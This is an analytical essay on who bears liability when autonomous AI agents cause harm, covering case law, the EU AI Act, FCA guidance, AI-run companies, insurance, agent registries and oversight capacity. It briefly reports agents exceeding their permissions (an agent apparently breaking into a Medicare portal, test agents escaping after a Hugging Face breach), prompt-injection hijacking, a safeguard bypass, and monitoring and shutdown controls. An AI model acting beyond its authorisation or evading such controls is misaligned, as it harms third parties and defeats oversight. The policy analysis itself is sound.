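In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how the law of mistake applies to contracts made by programs. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The court held that the reversal broke the contract. Since a program has no beliefs, the majority asked what its programmer had known, and found that he had not known of any mistake. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is less helpful for an agent that works out its own steps, because the programmer may never have considered the transaction in dispute.

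The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects people who make an error while dealing with someone else's program. They can cancel the transaction if the program provided no way to correct the error and they act promptly. This rule doesn't protect a firm whose own agent made the error.

### Who pays for the books

The bookshop has no contract with any of these parties, so it would probably sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss that the law compensates.

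| Possible defendant | What the bookshop would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The office manager (user) | She gave careless instructions or ignored a warning | She made a routine request, and her employer would normally answer for her mistakes anyway |
| The firm (deployer) | A reasonable firm would have limited quantities or required approval for bulk chemicals | Courts have yet to settle how much supervision is reasonable |
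| The developer | Careless design or testing made such an error likely, and harm to strangers was foreseeable | The technical evidence is expensive, and the developer holds most of it |
| The catalogue company (tool provider) | It described the product carelessly and should have foreseen this kind of harm | A vague listing is several steps removed from a leaking drum |

The delivery company and the maker of the drum might share the blame, but the firm is still the most promising defendant because it chose the agent, set its limits and can probably pay.

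If a human clerk had carelessly ordered the drums, the firm would have been liable for her negligence even if it had trained and supervised her well. This is vicarious liability, and it requires an employee who was at fault. Software cannot be negligent in law, so the bookshop has to find a careless decision by the firm or by a person working for it. The bookshop therefore has a harder case than if a clerk had ordered the drums, even though the damage to its books is the same.

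The bookshop also has a stronger legal claim because it lost physical goods. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, which agents that handle payments and records are especially likely to cause.

If the firm has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the developer. It would have to prove that the product fell short of what the contract promised, and software contracts often cap damages at the fees the customer has paid. A firm with a £2,400 annual subscription might therefore recover only £2,400 of the £20,000, unless a court found the cap unreasonable.

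Under product liability law, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that a defect caused the damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it. The directive doesn't cover property used only for business, so it could help a neighbour whose flat flooded but not the bookshop.

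### Court rulings and state laws

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested in its defence that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother died, and the chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, set out on another page of the same website, did not allow this.

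British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this a remarkable submission. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and owed Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to prove that he reasonably relied on the false statement and lost money as a result. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot gave advice rather than taking an action. But a company that lets an agent complete a purchase seems more clearly responsible than one whose chatbot misdescribes a discount.

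Companies that supply the software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could bring a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applications. The applicant had plausibly claimed that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their agent in the legal sense. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

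The Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity's shopping assistant treated the assistant as the user's tool, which suggests that responsibility lies more with the user. But the court did not settle who pays when an assistant buys the wrong thing.

Some US states have ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024), a company accused of breaking consumer-protection law can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers civil claims more widely and bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so the bookshop would still have to prove negligence.

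California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them must also publish their safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but none of that money would go to the bookshop.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone suffers a loss, but its rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it.

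These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and education, and from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted in June 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended use, which is hard to define for a product that can do almost anything on a computer. Ordering floor cleaner is not a listed high-risk use, but the same agent could be high-risk if the manager asked it to shortlist applicants for a cleaning job. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A single disclaimer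 would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested that customers could use the system for those purposes.

A customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider in law. The firm could therefore take on the duties of a software company by using its supply agent for a new high-risk purpose. The Omnibus eases this burden by requiring the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The original provider has none of these obligations if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use.

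Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people around it. The model's developer can't fully anticipate which tools and permissions an agent will later receive, and the deployer knows the setting but often doesn't know the model.

The Act's accuracy test also suits agents poorly. It works for a program that recognises images, because someone can check the answers. An agent that allocates scarce housing has to balance efficiency against fairness, and there may be no single correct answer to compare its decision with. Even on simple jobs, agents can fail in ways that a test score would not predict. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

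Classifying agents by risk looks like a more serious problem than testing their accuracy. Regulators can write better tests for high-risk agents, but the oversight duties don't apply to an agent outside that category, even if it can continually spend a company's money.

### The Financial Conduct Authority

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) largely avoids this problem because its rules apply to financial firms, whatever software they use. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms and its testing programmes, but creates no new rules. A bank remains responsible for results, including those of AI it buys from a supplier.

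The FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents so that they can monitor and manage them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). It also wants accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls in place before an agent starts work. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI before adding governance, which left gaps in accountability, and that others had accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them.

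A register of agents could be important evidence in a lawsuit. If the supply agent's entry listed the person responsible for it, its spending limit and the date of its last review, the bookshop would have something specific to challenge. A firm that couldn't say which agents it was running would struggle to show that it had supervised them with reasonable care.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't consider human review a sufficient safeguard against a model's mistakes. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that firms that keep relying on people to catch these mistakes should consider changing the model or how they use it. The FCA also expects individual senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their part of the business. They must understand enough to challenge technical experts, though they needn't be experts themselves.

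These expectations already affect many firms. In a Bank of England and FCA survey described in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents are not representative of the industry.

In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page for companies that plan to offer agents to consumers. A technology company whose agent gives financial advice or makes payments may need authorisation like any other financial firm. The guidance also covers banks dealing with their customers' own agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a bank should work out how to recognise an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. The bank should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment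 instructions and what liabilities it would take on by doing so.

### Whether there is a liability gap

Otsuka and colleagues claim that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. They point out that the AI Act classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate.

Courts rarely need a special law to hold someone responsible. No statute on airline chatbots existed when Moffatt won his case. Contract law makes the firm pay for the drums, negligence law gives the bookshop a claim, and company law identifies the business that has to answer it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law can hold the people behind AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, without asking what the program intended.

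This reply works well when a known, solvent company uses an agent carelessly. It is weaker when everyone was reasonably careful and the agent still did something that would have been negligent in a human employee. A human's employer would pay in that case, but the agent's deployer might not. Criminal law has a similar difficulty, because hacking offences usually require a person who knew the access was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have asked its agent to break into the Medicare portal.

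The bookshop may also struggle to prove its claim. It may need logs from the firm, test results from the developer and records from the catalogue company, and each can blame the other two. For a £20,000 claim, the experts could cost more than the books, which would make the bookshop's legal right too expensive to use.

The most direct remedy would be to extend vicarious liability to AI agents. A firm would have to pay whenever its agent, in the course of its work, did something that would have been negligent in a human employee. This could be harsh on a firm that had no way to detect a fault in the model. But the firm chose to use the agent, profits from it, and can bargain with the developer or buy insurance, while the bookshop could do none of these things. Lawmakers could make this change without creating a new kind of legal person.

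### Companies run by agents

Some governments want to go further and create companies that agents can run. A company is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The proposals in Argentina and Delaware would give this status to a company managed or operated by AI, not to the AI model itself.

The bill that Argentina's government sent to the Senate in late May 2026 defines an automated company as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without needing employees for ordinary operations, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. The company would pay for any damage out of its own assets. President Javier Milei promoted the idea as "non-human corporations", but CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that each company would still need a human administrator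 to oversee it. Senators discussed the bill in committee in June, and it had not become law as of early July.

Delaware's draft proposal would allow an "Artificial Intelligence Company" to be managed entirely by an AI agent. This matters because the state is home to about two-thirds of the largest US companies. The company would have a single member, either a person or another company, who supplies the capital. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the agent would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would not be liable for the company's debts unless the member left it short of capital or used it to commit fraud or break the law.

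The scheme would start as a 30-month experiment, with most individual tests limited to 24 months, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). A committee of state officials would decide which companies could take part, and each would need a minimum amount of capital and built-in guardrails. Companies would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. The authorities could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it, and consumer and criminal law would still apply, according to Arab48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Banking would be excluded. Legislators are expected to take up the draft in January 2027.

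Supporters argue that agents will do business anyway and that a clear legal form is better than none. Argentina's deregulation ministry told La Nación, in *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*, that an agent taking real risks needs its own assets and limited liability to be a legitimate economic actor. A separate company could also help the people it deals with, because they would know which entity to sue and its money would be separate from the owner's other business.

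One worry is that owners will put dangerous agents into companies with almost no assets. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the scheme could protect AI companies and investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, denies that the state aims to shield anyone and says it is trying to define who is liable.

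Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Suppose an AI-run company has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 million in damage, and a $5,000 monitoring system would reduce the chance to 1%. The system prevents an expected loss of

(0.02 − 0.01) × $1,000,000 = $10,000,

so it is well worth buying. But if the company has only $50,000, that is the most its owner can lose. To the owner, the system is worth

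(0.02 − 0.01) × $50,000 = $500.

The owner saves $4,500 by not buying it, and the public bears the extra risk.

Federico Sturzenegger, Argentina's deregulation minister, answers that ordinary companies also back their obligations only with their own assets (La Nación, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). He has a point, since anyone can already put a risky agent into an ordinary limited company. But an ordinary company has directors who may face personal consequences for their actions, and Delaware's version would replace them with software that has no savings or reputation.

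Delaware's capital requirement is a better answer, if the amount reflects the harm the agent could do. A company that writes newsletters needs much less capital than one that controls machinery. Disclosure mainly helps those who choose to deal with the company. A supplier who learns that a company is run by AI can ask for payment in advance, but disclosure does less for the bookshop, which never agreed to deal with it.

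University of Pennsylvania law professor David Hoffman said the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem". That seems right for most current uses, because a firm can own its supply agent and answer for it without any new kind of company. Argentina's version, which has a human administrator, gives up less than Delaware's. Utah and Idaho, by contrast, have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

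### What insurance covers

A firm's general liability policy would normally be the first place to look for the bookshop's £20,000, because such policies cover accidental damage to other people's property. But insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for injury and damage arising out of generative AI, written by Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. A firm with this exclusion might be covered for a clerk's mistake but not for the same mistake by an agent.

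Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends financial firms consider cyber insurance. But cyber policies mainly cover attacks and data breaches, so they are unlikely to pay for an agent's mistaken order. A few insurers sell specialist cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 a start-up called Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. If an agent has always made one bad order in a thousand, errors at that rate would not meet this condition.

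Insurance could also correct the incentives of a thinly funded company. If Delaware required the company in the example to carry $1 million of cover, the insurer's expected payout would be $20,000 a year without the monitoring system and $10,000 with it. If the insurer passed on the difference, the premium would fall by $10,000, so the owner would spend $5,000 on the system. Such an insurer would also charge less to a firm that requires approval for bulk chemical orders or limits how fast its agent can order.

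To offer a discount for supervision, an insurer has to know how much each control reduces losses. Car insurers have decades of claims data, but an agent's model may change several times a year, and each change makes the old claims less informative. Insurers could ask for logs and run their own tests, though this would be expensive for small policies. If they can't tell careful firms from careless ones, they will charge both the same, and the discount will disappear.

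Insurers also fear having many losses at once, since copies of one agent can all make the same mistake. If a faulty update made 1,000 supply agents misread a catalogue, claims of £20,000 each would come to £20 million. An insurer can limit its exposure by covering customers that use different models. It can also cap what it pays for any single fault, but that would leave some victims uncompensated.

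Britain has already combined compulsory insurance with easier claims for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured in an accident that the car causes while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for agents would let the bookshop collect its £20,000 without first working out whether to blame the firm, the developer or the catalogue company. The rule would probably make sense only for agents that can do serious damage, since compulsory cover for agents that do minor tasks, such as ordering stationery, would cost more than it was worth.

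## Who builds and runs the infrastructure

If the law made insurers pay for any damage an agent caused, they would need to find out which agent had caused it. They would rely on IDs and logs, which someone has to build, run and persuade other people to use.

### Controls that depend on other people

Persuasion matters more for some controls than for others, depending on who has to adopt them.

| Who has to adopt the control | Examples | When the firm benefits |
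|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | Human approval, spending limits, sandboxes, logs, backups | At once |
| The firm and one counterparty | An agreement to cancel mistaken orders | When that supplier agrees |
| Many organisations | Agent IDs, certificates, payment mandates, shared protocols, incident reporting | When enough of them take part |

Controls in the last row have network effects, meaning each user gains more as others join. This can keep a useful control from getting started. Suppose it costs the paper supplier £2,000 a year to check agent IDs, and each order with an ID saves it £5 in fraud and paperwork. Agents send it 1,000 orders a year. If every order carried an ID, the supplier would gain £3,000 a year. If fewer than 400 did, it would lose money by checking, so it wouldn't check, and its customers would have no reason to get IDs.

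A big enough participant can break this deadlock. A bank could require IDs for payments, or a developer could give every copy of its agent an ID by default.

Shared protocols spread more easily because they save work early on. If ten agent products each need their own connection to 40 suppliers' systems, engineers must build 400 connections. With a common protocol, they adapt each product and each system once, for a total of 50 adaptations. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for communication between agents.

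The same network effects later make a protocol hard to leave. A firm that moves to a better one loses contact with everyone still using the old one, so early design mistakes can last for years. This lock-in is less serious if someone keeps repairing the protocol. MCP at first had no standard way to authorise access to a remote tool. Its maintainers added one in March 2025 and were still revising the protocol in July 2026. But everyone who depends on MCP also depends on those maintainers, so it matters who they are.

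Google and Anthropic no longer formally own their protocols. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Block set up together. The fund's board controls money and membership, while MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Competitors therefore have less reason to fear that Anthropic or Google will shut them out. But many of the companies that pay for this work also sell agents, and they have much more influence over it than the paper supplier does.

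An open protocol doesn't prevent lock-in in other parts of the infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan points out that a platform could build an ID or certification system that works only for its own agents. A good record there couldn't be moved to another platform, much as a business can't move its Google Maps profile to Yelp.

### Whether companies can be left to build it

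Chan, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and led the earlier paper on agent infrastructure, still expects private companies to build most of what agents need, because they have incentives to do so. People prefer agents they can control, so developers have reason to build limited permissions, previews of an agent's actions and undo functions. Website operators want to keep out spam while letting useful agents make purchases, so they have reason to build ways to tell the two apart. Developers also want their agents to work with other agents, and existing internet standards bodies can help them agree on common formats.

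The incentive is weaker for risks that spread across many companies, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on such risks. If several businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, one prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack all of their agents. Companies might pool anonymised records to detect such failures, or agree on ways to restrict agents in an emergency, but competition may keep them from sharing enough. Chan notes that in finance, the US government standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash, and created a council to monitor risks across the system only after the 2008 crisis.

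The only job Chan finds that clearly needs government now is giving people a way to verify official IDs. If the firm's agent presents a government credential to a supplier, the supplier needs the government's public key to check it. Otherwise, he wants governments to watch for problems. For example, consumer agencies could test new agents, and security agencies could look for vulnerabilities. If private infrastructure turned out to be insecure, unfair to some agents or incompatible, governments could bring companies together, regulate them or set up their own institutions.

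Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that MCP and A2A can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. They consider these legal questions the most important part, and argue that rules written by the deploying organisation alone can't settle them.

Their alternative, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would put each agent on an independent legal registry and tie it there to one or more legal persons. They treat the registry as a job for government. Software would check each action against a machine-readable legal document before the agent took it. For the supply agent, that document could contain the firm's spending limit and the law on storing chemicals. Withdrawing the agent's legal authority would work as a kill switch.

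This would mean that the companies that build and deploy agents no longer control the record of legal responsibility. That seems right, because a company that may have to pay for an accident shouldn't be the only one that can say whose agent caused it. But the architecture is a much larger project than a register. Someone would have to translate law into rules a computer can apply, which is difficult for standards like "reasonable care". Blycha and colleagues list testing, a legislative basis and the governance of the registry among their open questions.

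Chan's argument also has a gap, because he considers users, websites and risks to the whole system but says little about an individual outsider whom an agent harms, such as the bookshop. The bookshop isn't a customer, and its ruined books don't threaten the economy, so a developer has little commercial reason to build controls to protect it unless the law makes someone pay for the damage.

So far the evidence is divided. MCP and A2A spread without government help, as Chan would expect. His case would be stronger if competing companies began to accept one another's agent IDs, or if developers promptly warned the people their agents harmed when no law required it. The Medicare portal breach is evidence against him on the second point, because OpenAI took weeks to notify the agency. Blycha and colleagues would have a stronger case if private registries withheld names from victims, or if courts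 often couldn't establish from companies' logs who had authorised an agent. But Chan warns that a government registry could also fail, because people might avoid it for fear of surveillance and governments may lack the skill to build it.

The two positions can be combined by pairing private protocols with an independent registry. Most countries divide commerce in much the same way, with private companies doing the trading and the state keeping the register of companies. The registry of agents could start with those that spend large sums or control dangerous equipment.

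### Public frameworks

In the United States, government work is mostly meant to help industry agree on standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* explains that without confidence in agents and ways for them to work together, companies may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The initiative, launched on 17 February 2026, supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security and identity, and its guidelines are voluntary.

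A separate NIST project on identity began that month with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It has since produced the ten tenets on identity and access. Biometric Update reports that the next steps are demonstrations with commercial products and then a practice guide. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. Starting with a firm's own agents is sensible, because the firm can control them. But a shop most needs to identify strangers' agents, and network effects make that problem the hardest for the market to solve.

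In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched guidance that it describes as the first governance framework specifically for agentic AI. In February, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also published guidance, a profile that adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to agents.

The United Arab Emirates has a compulsory system for its federal government only, in which every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. The government wants agents to handle half of federal services and operations within two years.

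In *Agentic AI Governance Doesn’t Have to Be Complicated*, a business adviser's guide, Glassman (2026) suggests comparing frameworks on four points: what an agent may do, who answers for it, how people can stop it, and how a business proves all this.

| | NIST's agent work | Singapore | Berkeley | UAE federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent may do | Only what its task needs, for a limited time | Suitable uses only, with limits on autonomy, tools and data | More oversight as autonomy increases | Nothing that decides a person's livelihood; no use in the riskiest services |
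| Who answers for it | Whoever launched the agent must be traceable | People, with human approval at set checkpoints | People with roles assigned in advance | A team in each ministry, led by a minister or agency head |
| How people stop it | Withdraw its access | Technical controls throughout its life, including access only to approved services | Shutdown procedures | Officials have described monitoring in more detail than stopping |
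| How compliance is shown | A record the agent can't alter | Testing, and openness with users | Risk assessments and monitoring | A central log, with audits by agents and people |

Glassman concludes that the frameworks don't really compete, and she is right that a firm could satisfy most of them with one register listing each agent, its owner, its limits and its last review. But they differ in whether they are mandatory. Companies can choose whether to follow NIST, Singapore's framework or Berkeley's profile, while a UAE ministry has to connect its agents.

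Voluntary guidance can still acquire some force. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts that NIST's documents will become de facto standards. If the bookshop sued, its lawyer could point out that the firm had ignored well-known advice on limiting an agent's access, and a court might treat that as evidence of carelessness. Companies' own statements can matter too. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and had misled people about safety.

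NIST and two security agencies also issued the October practices for developers that train and test agents. These are voluntary as well. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before agents resume work, and notifying the government. They might have helped before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI restarted its tests while the agents could still find another way out.

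### The UAE's control tower

The UAE's government avoids the adoption problem because it owns the agents and can order every ministry to connect them. Early on, officials reviewed all federal services and judged that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, but that the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. Reaching the 50% target with agents would therefore mean using them in about five of every seven eligible services, which leaves little room for any that prove harder than expected.

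Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said no agent may make a decision that affects someone's livelihood. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) gives passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task suitable for agents. But the government's first agents also cover tax auditing, and an audit can affect a shopkeeper's livelihood even if an official makes the final decision.

Each federal body has an implementation team led by a minister or agency head, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. Ministries therefore know who is in charge, but this doesn't by itself give citizens a way to appeal. *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency, WAM, reports that Gabon's digital minister addressed harm to citizens at the event where Al Olama described the tower. The minister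 said that the institution that deploys an agent should answer for any such harm, which the article presents as the minister's view, not as a UAE rule.

Al Olama spoke about the federal tower's logging and auditing, which would not by themselves stop an agent. The tower might also have a way to shut agents down. Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, has a separate programme for more than 50 local government bodies that includes the ability to shut down a misbehaving model, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026).

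In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen praises the tower and proposes three additions. Each agent would have an identity tied to an accountable person or institution, its authority would be narrow and easy to revoke everywhere at once, and an auditor could verify its record without relying on the agent or its supplier. McMullen runs a company that sells controls for agents, so she has an interest in the conclusion, but all three additions would fix real weaknesses in a system that only monitors agents.

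Independence is the hardest of these to achieve when the government runs the agents, keeps the log and appoints the auditors. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* notes that the country lacks democratic checks and has limited press freedom. Ministers could learn a great deal about their agents from the tower while citizens learn very little.

### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

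At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, which was available to the public.

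The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Continuing to serve everyone would have broken the law, and addresses and payment cards would have allowed only a guess at nationality, so Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

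Agents make such an order even harder to follow. If the supply agent had run on Fable 5, Anthropic would have known the firm's account, but not the nationality of the office manager, her colleagues or anyone else whose request reached the model through the agent. An agent ID that named the firm would not have supplied that information. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control who used a restricted model through internal tools and autonomous agents, and might be responsible when foreign employees used one indirectly.

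Access returned first where there were few users to check. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but many more users, and it remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

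A digital credential that proved only a person's nationality could have kept many Americans connected. Chan thinks governments are needed for this kind of infrastructure, because only a government can vouch for its own citizens. A few weeks' notice would also have helped, since Anthropic could have started by checking the staff of its large customers.

Verification would not have settled whether the order was justified. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes critics who considered the order absurd and others who thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. Better identity checks could even make poorly justified orders last longer. A government is under pressure to end a general shutdown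 because it hurts so many people, but an order that excludes only a small group might last for years with little protest. Any system for checking nationality therefore needs a quick way to challenge the order behind it.

### Agreements within and between countries

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. The external auditor could still be useful if it sees the companies' records and can publish what they show.

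Even binding national rules are hard to apply to agents that act across borders. Suppose the firm is in Leeds, the supplier in Poland, the agent's developer in California and the registry in Singapore. A Polish court can order the supplier to produce its records, but it can't easily make the registry name the firm. A developer with offices in many countries has something to lose if it ignores a foreign regulator, but someone running an open model on a rented server may not.

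Technical standards solve part of this. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a group on identity for people and agents in July with the support of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update. The ITU group that writes security standards had 25 projects on agentic AI under way, up from eight a year earlier. Their work could let a Polish supplier read an ID issued in Singapore, but it can't make the IDs mandatory and doesn't establish who inspects agents or what the penalties are.

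On 21 September, 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models by independent evaluators. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign.

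Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. He suggested the ITU as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. The nuclear comparison is only partly helpful. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but people can copy a model's files and run agents on ordinary rented computers. Inspecting a few large developers would be more practical than finding every agent.

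The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build support before a larger dialogue in May 2027. The meeting can't bind anyone, and governments would still have to agree on whether a test in one country counts in another and whether an international body could enforce anything itself. The main obstacle, which Al Olama described in Dubai, is that a country that accepts limits puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals refuse them. Balakrishnan would therefore start with comparable tests and shared incident reports, which put a country at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down its own developers would.

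### What developers disclose

Auditors, insurers and foreign regulators all need to know how developers test their agents, but most developers publish very little about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 leading agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing how a system behaves and how the developer tested it.

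Many developers build agents on another company's model, so a customer may find a long safety report for the model but nothing about the agent. The report can't show what happens once someone gives the model a purchasing account, a memory and permission to create sub-agents.

The Index came out in February 2026, before the year's worst incidents became public, and some developers may have published more since. It also measures what developers disclose, not how safe their agents are. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, but a customer cannot tell that developer from one that ran no tests.

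## Whether supervision can keep pace with agents

Even if every developer published its test results and every firm kept perfect logs, someone would still have to understand them in time to act. This is difficult because agents act faster than people can review, act in groups whose joint effect no single log shows, and may come to understand a task better than their supervisor. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Slowing the supply agent down gives the office manager time to read its contracts, but this doesn't help if she can't tell a good contract from a bad one.

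### Agents that outrun their reviewers

A company with 1,000 busy agents can't have people look at every action, and they may not even have time to check every alert from its monitor. Suppose a reviewer can properly check 40 alerts a day and the monitor produces 60. The backlog grows by 20 a day, and after 20 working days it holds 400 alerts, or ten days' work. The reviewer can fall further behind or start approving actions without looking at them.

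*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When alerts exceed it, the company would slow the agents, pause the least important ones or hire more reviewers.

This makes speed the easiest difficulty to deal with, because a company can always make its agents wait. But waiting costs money, and a firm whose agents wait may lose business to faster competitors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competition already forces trading firms to use programs much faster than the people overseeing them. Waiting can also be dangerous, such as when an agent is defending a network against an attack. In such cases people have to set the agent's limits beforehand.

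### Errors that spread through a group

Even slow agents can produce a joint result that nobody has checked. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could affect each other directly, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 4,950 for 100.

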